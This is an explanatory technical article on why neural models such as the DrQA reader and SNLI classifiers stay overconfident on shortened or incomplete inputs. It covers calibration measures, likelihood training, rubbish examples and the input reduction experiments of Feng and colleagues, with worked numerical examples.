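# Overconfident predictions by neural models on incomplete input

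## What it means for a model to be overconfident on incomplete input

A neural model is overconfident on incomplete input when the input lacks information needed to settle the answer and the model's confidence does not fall far enough as a result. A model that answers questions or classifies sentences computes a probability for each possible answer and gives the most probable one; its confidence is the probability of that answer. People and other systems use this confidence to decide how to act. For example, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence. This only works if the model's confidence falls when it has too little information.

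*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a reading model. In the passage the model received, John Jacob Astor IV invests $100,000 in a new lighting system, and Nikola Tesla spends the money on his Colorado Springs experiments instead. The model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with "Colorado Springs experiments", at a confidence of 0.78. The researchers then deleted words from the question, least important first, and left the passage unchanged. When only the word "did" remained, the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91, although a person given the passage and that one word could not tell what the question was.

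### The two tasks

The Tesla example comes from reading comprehension, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a given passage. In 2018, models were usually trained on version 1.1 of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write questions about them and highlight each answer in the text, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. Every answer is a span, meaning an unbroken run of words in the passage, and any span is a candidate.

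The workers who wrote SQuAD's questions had the answers in front of them, so nearly every question can be answered from its passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues showed each development and test question to at least two more workers, who could submit it without marking an answer if they found none. For 2.6% of the questions, at least one of these workers did so. If the training questions are similar, a model trained on SQuAD hardly ever sees a question that its passage doesn't answer, and even those questions are labeled with a span.

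The other task is textual entailment, in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). The standard dataset of the period was SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, with 570,152 pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how it was built. Most of the premises were captions of photographs. Workers saw the caption but not the photograph, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave as examples a sentence about animals outdoors (true), one about puppies chasing a stick (possibly true) and one about pets sitting on a couch (false). Since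 each worker wrote one sentence per label, the three labels are almost equally frequent, and random guessing is right about a third of the time.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one number, a score, for each possible answer. A score can take any value. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

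p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Suppose an entailment model scores entailment 2, neutral 0 and contradiction 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 1 and 1, so entailment gets a probability of 0.79 and the other two labels get about 0.11 each. If the entailment score rises to 4, its probability rises to 0.96.

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between the scores. The scores −10, −12 and −12 give the same probabilities as 2, 0 and 0. The probabilities therefore can't show whether all the scores were very low, which might indicate that no label fits the input.

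The SQuAD model in the Tesla example, the reading component of a system named DrQA, has the same property. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) explains that the model gives every word of the passage two scores, one as the possible start of the answer and one as its possible end. It exponentiates each set of scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities, then picks the span of at most sixteen words with the highest product of start and end probability. Each set of probabilities must total 1 within a paragraph, so it is of little use for deciding whether the paragraph is any good. When the system had to choose among several paragraphs, Chen and colleagues compared the exponentials without dividing by the sum, to make the scores compatible across paragraphs.

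So the DrQA reader cannot assign any probability to "the passage does not settle this". Its probabilities for the words of the passage must add up to 1, but they can be spread over many words. The two sentences about Astor's money contain thirty words, so equal scores would give each word a probability of about 0.03 as the start of the answer, or less if the passage is longer. The missing option therefore explains why the model answers "did" at all, but not why the probability is as high as 0.91.

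In SNLI, the label "neutral" means that the hypothesis could be true or false of the scene described in the premise. This is a judgement about two complete sentences, so the label is not a way to report that the input is incomplete. A model can be wrongly confident in "neutral", as it can in any other label.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and calibrated when the two match. In the example that Guo and colleagues use, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 of them right, and the same has to hold at every other level of confidence. They found in 2017 that, on ordinary, complete images, a 110-layer classifier was much more confident on average than it was accurate, whereas the two figures nearly matched for a small five-layer network of an older design.

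The common summary figure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, split into two bins by confidence. The upper bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90, of which 45 are right, so its accuracy is 0.75 and the model is overconfident by 0.15. The lower bin holds 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.40, of which 20 are right, so its accuracy is 0.50 and the model is underconfident by 0.10. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. Comparing the overall confidence of 0.70 with the overall accuracy of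 0.65 would give a gap of only 0.05, because the overconfidence in one bin partly cancels the underconfidence in the other.

Expected calibration error has known weaknesses. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes a model that ignores its input and always predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.7. Its calibration error is zero on a dataset in which seven of ten pictures show cats. The result also depends on the number of bins, since gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel within a bin just as they can across the whole dataset. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, call expected calibration error perhaps the most widely used measure. They note, however, that its binned version can be zero for a miscalibrated model, and that no method can reliably estimate the true error for every possible data distribution, however large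 the sample. Their own method sorts predictions by confidence instead of binning them and compares each with its neighbour, because neighbours have almost the same confidence and should be right about equally often.

Incomplete input raises a more basic difficulty that better estimation does not remove. Calibration is a property of a whole collection of inputs, so good results on complete questions can hide bad results on incomplete ones. For example, a model might make 100 predictions, each with a confidence of exactly 0.9, and get 78 of 80 complete questions and 12 of 20 incomplete questions right. It is perfectly calibrated at 0.9 because 90 of the 100 predictions are right, yet it is right on only 60% of the incomplete questions.

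### Overconfidence on a single input

A definition that applies to "did" therefore has to be based on the input itself. A model is overconfident on an input when its confidence is higher than the chance that its answer is right, given only the information in that input. Someone who had read the Tesla passage might have used the word "did" to ask when Astor invested, how much he invested, or what Tesla did with the money. If these were the only possible questions and were equally likely, "Colorado Springs experiments" would be right one time in three, and a confidence of 0.91 would be far too high.

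The three questions are invented, and the true chance is hard to pin down. It need not be spread evenly over the passage, because crowd workers choose some kinds of answer more often than others. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 31.8% of SQuAD answers are common noun phrases and only 3.7% are clauses. A model that was given only "did" and favoured noun phrases would be using real information, much as the model that always predicts "cat" uses the frequency of cats. Under the definition, such a model is overconfident only if its confidence exceeds what that information supports.

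A model can be overconfident on incomplete input even when its confidence falls. In an SNLI example from Feng and colleagues, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis describes two men dancing there. The model answered "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.977. With only the word "dancing" left in the hypothesis, it still answered "contradiction", with a confidence of 0.706. That is much too high, because people are dancing in the premise, so the word "dancing", if it describes anything, describes the scene correctly.

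Counting errors on the shortened inputs doesn't reveal this overconfidence, because Feng and colleagues deleted a word only if the model's answer stayed the same. The model's accuracy on the shortened questions is therefore identical to its accuracy on the originals. Under the original answer key, "did" counts as a question answered correctly with 0.91 confidence. This means little, because the fragment was made from the original question by deletions that preserved the model's answer.

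Feng and colleagues tested human readers instead. Crowd workers who saw whole SQuAD questions scored 80.58 out of 100 on word overlap with the correct answer, and those who saw the shortened ones scored 31.72. This is good evidence that the shortened questions had lost most of the information, but it doesn't directly measure the chance in the definition, because a person may miss a regularity in the dataset that a model has rightly learned.

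Another approach, which Pavlovic describes, is to have many people label the same input and compare the model's probabilities with the spread of their votes. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels each for about a tenth of the SNLI pairs, and annotators disagreed on some pairs even though the input was complete. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella, and the hypothesis is that she is a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. A model that gave "neutral" a probability of 0.98 would match the official label but still look overconfident compared with those votes, although five votes are too few to estimate the right probability precisely.

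### Three situations that look alike

Researchers have studied missing information in three settings, and a result from one does not automatically hold in the others.

In the Tesla example, the model was trained on whole questions and given a shortened one only at test time. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why its confidence is then hard to interpret. They imagine a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative and then receives a blank placeholder instead of a word. Because the placeholder never occurred in training, the model never learned how to respond to it, and its response depends largely on its design and random initial weights. "Did" is a milder case, since the word occurs in many SQuAD questions, though hardly ever as the whole question. The model's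 confidence of 0.91 may come partly from what it learned about passages and answers and partly from its design and initial weights, and we can't separate these influences using the number alone.

Partial input is normal, however, for a model trained on it from the start. The procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) is to choose part of the input, such as the hypothesis without the premise, cut every training and test example down to that part, then train a new model from scratch and test it. If the workers who wrote the false sentences tended to use certain words, the model can learn that pattern, and the dataset's statistics may fully justify a confident answer. The experiment therefore tests the dataset. Success with partial input shows that a cue exists, but a model that reads both sentences may or may not use it (*Auditing Failure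 Attribution*, 2026).

Users also leave things out of their questions. Feng and colleagues present their result as a case of incomplete user input, which is somewhat of a stretch, because no user typed "did". The word remained because deleting the others left the answer unchanged. Questions tend to remain fluent when users omit something. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) imitate this in *Wrong with Confidence* by removing the person or thing a question is about, so that a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of becomes "Of which tribe was this chief?" They cite an analysis by Watson and colleagues of 369,837 real queries, in which missing information was associated with more false statements by language models. That analysis cannot separate the effect of the omission from the difficulty of the questions, so Sadi and colleagues put the same questions to their models in both complete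 and incomplete form.

Unlike the DrQA reader, a chat model can decline to answer or ask which chief the user means, and its probabilities are often unavailable. The service that Sadi and colleagues used returned none, so they had raters judge the model's verbal confidence, meaning how certain its wording sounded. A user without access to the probabilities can judge the model's confidence only by that wording.

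## Why maximum likelihood training permits high confidence on incomplete input

Feng and colleagues attribute neural models' confident answers on fragments such as "did" mainly to maximum likelihood training, which they think leaves the models without accurate estimates of uncertainty. This could happen in two ways. Training might push confidence too high on every input, including complete ones, in which case stopping it sooner might help. Or it might produce sensible confidence on complete inputs without constraining confidence on fragments, because the training data contain none. Stopping sooner would not help in that case.

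### The likelihood loss

Maximum likelihood training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into scores, so that the correct labels of the training examples become as probable as possible. In practice, one minimises the negative log-likelihood, also known as cross-entropy. For a single example this is

loss = −log p(correct label)

and the total is the sum over all training examples. With natural logarithms, an example costs 0 if the correct label has a probability of 1, 0.69 if it has a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it has a probability of 0.01. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive.

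Training proceeds in small steps, and the gradient, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with each score, gives their direction. If c is the correct label, putting the softmax formula into the loss gives

loss = −z(c) + log [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

The first term changes at a rate of −1 with the correct score and doesn't depend on the others. The second changes with each score z(k) at the rate exp(z(k)) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is just p(k). The gradient is therefore the predicted probability minus the label:

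gradient for score z(k) = p(k) − y(k)

Here y(k) is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The gradient is negative for the correct label's score and positive for the rest. Since training moves against the gradient, each step tends to raise the correct label's score and lower the others, as *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) points out.

The table shows what this means for a three-label entailment model when "entailment" is correct.

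| Scores (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Probability of entailment | Loss | Gradient for the entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.36 | 1.03 | −0.64 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.24 | −0.21 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 0.036 | −0.035 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 | −0.005 |

The model's answer is right in every row, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the loss keeps falling as the confidence rises. The gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) notes that the loss can't reach its minimum with finite scores, and approaches it only when the score for the correct answer is far larger than the others. The paper suggests that training toward this minimum makes a model too confident.

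Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a precise version of this for linear models, whose scores are weighted sums of the input's features. If such a model can classify all its training examples correctly and nothing limits the size of its weights, the loss approaches zero and the weights grow forever, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The model's answers depend only on the relative sizes of the weights, which converge very slowly. The answers can therefore keep improving long after the model stops making training errors, while its confidence keeps rising. The proof extends to deep networks only in a restricted setting, but experiments on deep networks show much the same pattern.

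### Overfitting the likelihood

Rising confidence does no harm on training examples that the model gets right, but the model can also become more confident in its wrong answers on new examples. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes. When they reduced the size of the training steps after 250 epochs (passes through the training data), the error and the loss on test images both dropped immediately. After that, the test loss rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting the likelihood, becoming better at choosing the class but worse at estimating how likely its choice was to be right.

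Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, examined which images cause the rise in test loss. They trained a 50-layer network on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. After epoch 150, the average test loss rose entirely because of the misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the network was becoming more confident whether it was right or wrong. By epoch 300 it classified every training image correctly, but over the next 50 epochs training still moved some of these images into the highest of 25 confidence bins.

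A model's accuracy and loss can move in opposite directions. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains this by splitting the loss into two parts. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, always with a confidence of 0.9, and is right 75% of the time. Its average loss is 0.65. If it gave the same answers with a confidence of 0.75, its average loss would be 0.56. The difference of 0.09 is the calibration error, which adjustments after training, such as temperature scaling, can reduce. The remaining 0.56 is the refinement error, which depends on how well the model tells the classes apart. In an 18-layer image classifier, Berta and colleagues found that the two errors reached their minima at different times during training, and the epoch with the lowest total loss minimized neither.

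Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, lists large networks, scarce or noisy data, uneven class sizes and weak regularisation as contributing causes of overfitting. Regularisation refers to methods that restrain a model's fit to its training data. Guo and colleagues also found that larger networks and weaker regularisation were associated with worse calibration, but did not claim to have shown causation.

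All of these results are about complete images. If overfitting also explained high confidence on fragments of text, an early version of a reading model should be less confident on them, and deleting words should change its answer sooner. Feng and colleagues tested this by running input reduction, their word-deletion procedure, on versions of the DrQA reader saved after every epoch. The earlier versions gave similar results. This is fairly strong evidence that late overfitting is not the main cause, but Feng and colleagues give no figures for individual epochs, so longer training may still make the problem somewhat worse.

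The test is less informative about the likelihood loss in general, because even the earliest saved version had been through the whole training set once, and every step of that pass had pushed up the scores of correct answers. The test does suggest that stopping early would not fix the overconfidence on fragments. Stopping early can also raise the error on complete inputs. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the epoch with the best calibration on held-out validation images, calibration on the test images improved but the test error was significantly higher.

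### Fragments are missing from the training data

A standard result seems to contradict the idea that maximum likelihood causes overconfidence. As Guo and colleagues note, the expected loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Berta and colleagues call a loss with this property strictly proper. In the two-answer example, where the model is right 75% of the time, a confidence of 0.75 gives an average loss of 0.56. Overconfidence at 0.9 raises the loss to 0.65, and underconfidence at 0.6 raises it to 0.61.

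However, the expected loss is an average over inputs, and the weight of each input is the probability P(x) that it occurs:

expected loss = sum over inputs x of P(x) × (average loss on x)

If an input never occurs, P(x) is zero, and the model can assign it any probabilities without changing the expected loss. "Did" is very nearly such an input, so the model's confidence of 0.91 on it has almost no effect on the expected loss. That confidence is a by-product of fitting the weights to whole questions. High confidence is often right for whole questions, so a model could be perfectly calibrated on them and still be very confident on "did".

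An additive model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an entailment model starts with a baseline score for each label and adds a fixed contribution for every word in the hypothesis. The premise describes two dogs running through a field, and the hypothesis is "Pets are sitting on a couch." Given this premise, "couch" adds 3 to the contradiction score, "sitting" adds 1 to it, and "pets" adds 1 to the entailment score. The baselines and all other tokens contribute 0. The scores are then 4 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 0 for neutral, which gives a confidence of 0.94 in "contradiction".

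Deleting "are", "on" and "a" leaves this confidence unchanged. Deleting "pets" raises it to 0.96, because "pets" was the only word that supported a different label. Deleting "sitting" lowers it to 0.91. "Couch" alone therefore keeps almost all of the full sentence's confidence. In this model, removing a word has the same effect as replacing it with one that contributes nothing, so the model can't distinguish missing words from uninformative ones.

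Different contributions could give low confidence on the fragment, but the training loss does not favor them. Suppose that every training hypothesis ends with a full stop. If we add 3 to the baseline for contradiction and let the full stop subtract 3, all complete sentences keep the same scores, so the training loss is unchanged. But "couch" without a full stop now has a contradiction score of 6, and the confidence is 0.995. If we instead subtract 3 from the baseline and let the full stop add 3, the contradiction score for "couch" is 0 and each label has a probability of 0.33. The original model and these two variants give the same predictions on every training example, but they assign contradiction probabilities of 0.91, 0.995 and 0.33 to the same fragment. Which model we get depends on the initial weights and the training procedure.

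The models that Feng and colleagues studied are not additive. Both the DrQA reader and their entailment model process words with a recurrent network, in which the effect of one word depends on the words around it. Such models have even more ways to make the same predictions on all the training examples but different predictions on fragments. The additive example can therefore show only that high confidence is possible, not how it arose in the real models.

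### Rubbish examples

Image classifiers can also be overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use the term "rubbish class examples" for inputs that a person would not put in any of the classes. They tested classifiers trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, on 10,000 images of random noise, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave some digit a probability above 0.5. A neural network with a softmax layer made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%.

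The high confidence arises partly because softmax probabilities must add up to 1. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave each digit its own independent probability, so that the network could reject all ten, the error rate fell to 68%. But the average confidence on errors was still 87.9%, so letting the network reject the input did not eliminate the overconfidence.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the remaining errors to neural networks behaving much like linear models. A linear model's scores are weighted sums, so they become more extreme as the input moves away from the training data. A simple softmax classifier without hidden layers made errors on 59.8% of the noise images. A radial basis function network, whose scores fade to zero as the input moves away from certain stored points, made none. Some kinds of classifier can therefore avoid high confidence on noise.

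*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition, scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's confidence toward 1. A ReLU network is built from weighted sums and units that replace negative values with zero. It divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually stays in a single region, where each label's score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the highest score and the others then grows without limit, so the softmax probability of the top label approaches 1. The condition is that no region has two labels with identical linear parts.

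The theorem requires inputs of unlimited size, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Their experiments on images nevertheless showed the effect. They scaled up noise images until a normally trained classifier reached 99.9% confidence, then brought the pixel values back into the valid range. On each of four datasets, the classifier's confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

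The theorem applies even less to short texts. A text model has a finite vocabulary and represents each word by a fixed set of numbers, so nobody can enter "did" with its numbers multiplied by a thousand. The recurrent networks in Feng and colleagues' two text models are not ReLU networks either. Deleting words also isn't much like moving outward in one direction, because in the additive model above it removes contributions and brings the scores closer to the baseline. The theorem is a good argument that models don't automatically have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot explain a confidence of 0.91 on one word.

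The linear explanation itself is also in doubt. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it mainly for adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes two classes of images that a linear classifier separates perfectly without having any adversarial examples, so linearity alone is not enough to cause them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region, and found that they do not. Neither result changes the measurements on noise, but both make it less likely that one simple property of neural networks explains all these failures.

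Another of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments fits well with the idea that the missing training data cause the overconfidence. They trained the same type of network to make no errors on random noise, with no loss of accuracy on real digits. So the network could represent low confidence on noise, but ordinary training had not taught it to. The improvement was narrow, because it still failed on noise that the researchers had altered slightly to raise the network's confidence in one of the classes.

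### What an ideal predictor would report

Feng and colleagues say that their shortened inputs meet the definition of rubbish examples. For many of them this isn't quite right. Random noise is not a picture of any digit, so there is no correct label to find. "Dancing", by contrast, is what remains of a hypothesis that did have a label, and we just don't know which hypothesis it was. An ideal predictor would consider every complete hypothesis that the fragment could have come from and average their label probabilities:

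p(label | fragment) = sum over completions c of P(c | fragment) × p(label | c)

P(c | fragment) is the probability that c was the complete hypothesis, given the fragment. The premise stays the same throughout.

In the SNLI example, the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street. The model gave "contradiction" a probability of 0.706 when only "dancing" remained of the hypothesis. The following table lists four possible completions. All its weights and label probabilities are invented.

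| Completion | Weight | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man and a woman are dancing | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| A couple is dancing at a wedding | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Two men are dancing on the street | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Nobody is dancing | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Weighted average | | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

The probability of contradiction is 0.40 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.34, about half of the model's 0.706. The ideal predictor would predict "entailment" by a narrow margin, with a confidence of 0.40. The probability of contradiction would reach 0.706 only if the last two completions had a combined weight of about 0.74 instead of 0.30. That seems implausible for this premise, because a worker who has to write something false about people dancing can easily choose another activity.

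The weights should reflect what people write, not how the researchers chose which words to delete. The premise and the word "dancing" don't reveal that the model answered "contradiction" after every deletion. Someone who knew this from the experiment could reasonably bet on contradiction, because the model is usually right about complete hypotheses.

In this example the ideal probabilities are fairly close to one third each, but other incomplete inputs can justify more confidence. If the remaining word were "sleeping", most completions would probably contradict the premise, so an ideal predictor would be quite confident. Dataset artefacts, such as words that workers prefer when they write false sentences, can also justify some confidence. In reading comprehension, a uniform distribution over the words of a passage would nearly always be wrong, because an answer is more likely to start with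 "Colorado" than with "to".

Human answers also show that shortened inputs can retain some information about the correct label. Feng and colleagues showed crowd workers shortened SNLI hypotheses together with their premises. The workers chose the correct label for 27.66% of the entailment examples, 52.66% of the neutral ones and 60.60% of the contradictions, an average of 47% over the three labels. People who ignored the text would average about 33%, however often they chose each label. Other fragments may be less informative, because the researchers sampled only examples that the model had classified correctly, and the deletions had preserved its answer.

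High confidence on a fragment is therefore not an error in itself, and the lowest possible confidence is not always the right target. Goodfellow and colleagues would prefer nearly uniform probabilities for rubbish inputs, which makes sense for random noise. Entropy regularisation rewards spread-out probabilities on fragments, so it applies the same target to both "dancing" and "sleeping", but that confidence would be much too low for "sleeping".

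The likelihood loss could in principle produce the ideal probabilities without any such extra reward. Suppose the training data contained many hypotheses shortened to "dancing", each with the label of its complete version, and the choice of deleted words did not depend on the label. With the proportions in the table, predicting 0.40, 0.26 and 0.34 would give an average loss of 1.08. Assigning 0.706 to contradiction and dividing the rest equally would give 1.38, so training would push the confidence down.

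Feng and colleagues conclude from the checkpoint test that we need new training objectives that account for uncertainty. This calculation suggests that the old objective may be adequate if the training data include many examples of each incomplete input with the same or similar premises. If "dancing" appeared only once with a given premise, the model could again reduce its training loss by becoming certain of that single label.

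## How input reduction finds confident fragments

Input reduction repeatedly deletes the least important word from an input for as long as the model gives the same answer. Feng and colleagues designed it to test the common practice of explaining a prediction by highlighting the words that matter most to the model. If the prediction really depends on the highlighted words, deleting the others should leave a short text that a person also finds informative. Instead, the procedure often left fragments such as "did" and "dancing".

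### The algorithm

Feng and colleagues define a word's importance as the drop in confidence when one removes it:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

Here x is the input, y is the model's answer to the complete input, and f(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y. A word's importance is negative if removing it makes the model more confident in y.

For example, the additive entailment model described earlier, whose numbers are invented, labels "Pets are sitting on a couch" a contradiction with a confidence of 0.94. Removing "couch" would lower the confidence to 0.42, so the importance of "couch" is about 0.51. "Sitting" has an importance of 0.09, "are", "on" and "a" have 0, and "pets" has −0.03. Input reduction would therefore delete "pets" first, although it is the subject of the sentence.

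The model's confidence before a deletion is the same whichever word is removed, so removing the least important word leaves the model most confident in its answer. This is one reason confidence can rise as the text gets shorter.

Calculating importance exactly takes one run of the model for every word in the input. Feng and colleagues used a faster approximation based on the gradient. A text model represents each word by a vector of numbers, its embedding. If the confidence were a linear function of the embedding e(i), setting that embedding to zero would lower the confidence by

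importance of word i ≈ e(i) · (gradient of f(y | x) with respect to e(i))

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. One pass forward and one pass backward through the network give this value for every word. The approximation could easily be poor, since the confidence isn't linear and a word with a zero embedding still takes up a place in the sentence. However, Feng and colleagues report that it selected the same words for removal as the exact calculation.

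The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the complete input and record its answer.
2. Compute the importance of every remaining word for that answer.
3. Delete the least important word and run the model again.
4. If the answer is the same, go back to step 2. If it has changed, restore the last word and stop.

Input reduction doesn't use the correct answer, and it sets no minimum confidence. It would accept a deletion that halved the model's confidence if the original answer still had the highest probability.

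Always deleting the least important word may not produce the shortest possible fragment, because a different early deletion might have allowed more deletions later. Feng and colleagues therefore added a beam search, which tries several of the least important words at each step and follows more than one shortened version. They set the maximum width to five, since larger beams gave comparable results. With L words left, the width is

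width = max(1, min(5, L − 3))

so the search considers five candidates when at least eight words remain, three when six remain, and only one when four or fewer remain.

They ran this search on the validation examples of three datasets. For SQuAD, they used the DrQA reader, shortened only the question and required the model to select exactly the same span. For SNLI, they used BiMPM (Bilateral Multi-Perspective Matching), which compares the two sentences in several ways before classifying the pair, and they shortened only the hypothesis. For visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture, they shortened only the question.

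The search reduced SQuAD questions from an average of 11.5 words to 2.27, SNLI hypotheses from 7.5 to 1.50, and questions about pictures from 6.2 to 2.30. Confidence was slightly lower on the shortened SQuAD and SNLI inputs than on the complete ones, and higher on the shortened picture questions.

### One question, word by word

The final fragment alone doesn't show when the question stopped being answerable. Feng and colleagues also give the whole sequence of deletions for a question about the Super Bowl. According to the passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The model answered "Stanford University" at every step. The last column of the table shows the model's score for the span, which is the product of the start and end probabilities.

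| Question | Start | End | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
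| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Input reduction first removed "Broncos", the least important word in the question according to the gradient. Without it, the question could be about either team, and the passage gives a practice venue for both. If the two teams were equally likely, "Stanford University" should get a probability of about 0.5. The wording might favor Stanford somewhat, because the passage uses "practiced" only for the Broncos and a question writer may have copied that verb. But the model's start and end probabilities were still 0.92 and 0.88, almost the same as before.

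This second line is better evidence of overconfidence than the fragment at the bottom. It is only one word shorter than a real question, and we know fairly precisely what that word added, since it identified the team, yet the model didn't respond to its removal. Feng and colleagues describe the confidence as high throughout the sequence, but in the last line, removing "Where" lowered the start probability to 0.40 and the end probability to 0.50.

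Other SQuAD fragments show a similar loss. Input reduction shortened "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" to "Who the defeat the", although the passage names two teams that the Broncos beat. It shortened "Where was the Manned Spacecraft Center located?" to "Where", although that passage mentions Houston, the Langley Research Center and Cape Canaveral. These fragments still indicate what kind of answer to look for, but not which one.

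### How much information the fragments keep

Feng and colleagues obtained the crowd-worker scores mentioned earlier by showing complete inputs and fragments to separate groups, using 200 examples per task. The SQuAD scores are again word overlap (F1), and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. In a second experiment, workers saw each original input with two shortened versions of equal length, one produced by input reduction and one by deleting random words, and chose which shortened version they preferred.

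| Task | Complete input | Fragment | Preferred the fragment to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| Visual questions | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

On SQuAD and SNLI, the workers' preferences were close to an even split. With 200 independent judgments per figure, random choices would produce a result between about 43% and 57% in 95 of 100 repetitions, so only the entailment and visual-question figures would stand out, and for entailment the workers preferred the random deletions. The words that mattered most to the model therefore seemed no more useful to people than randomly chosen ones. However, a preference between two bad fragments is a weak measure of information. Asking a third group to answer the randomly shortened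 questions would have been more informative.

Accuracy drops sharply on SQuAD and for entailment, but by only 2.74 points for neutral and 15.60 for contradiction. Accuracy for neutral was already low on complete inputs. Annotators disagree most on this label, even when they see both sentences. Bowman and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) and found 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. They used a closed group of about 30 trusted workers, whose individual labels matched the consensus 89.0% of the time. Feng and colleagues' workers averaged only 69% accuracy across the three labels on complete inputs.

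People who can't tell what a fragment means may also choose "neutral" more often, and be right by luck when the original label was neutral. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that workers know the label for a share q of the examples, whatever the label is, and guess on the rest. The accuracy for each label is then

accuracy = q + (1 − q) × (share of guesses that go to this label)

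The three shares of guesses add up to 1, so the three accuracies add up to 1 + 2q. The accuracies add up to 2.08 for complete inputs, which gives q = 0.54, and to 1.41 for fragments, which gives q = 0.20. The share of guesses that are "neutral" would then be 3% on complete inputs and 40% on fragments. So the workers could have lost more than half of their knowledge while their accuracy on neutral examples hardly changed.

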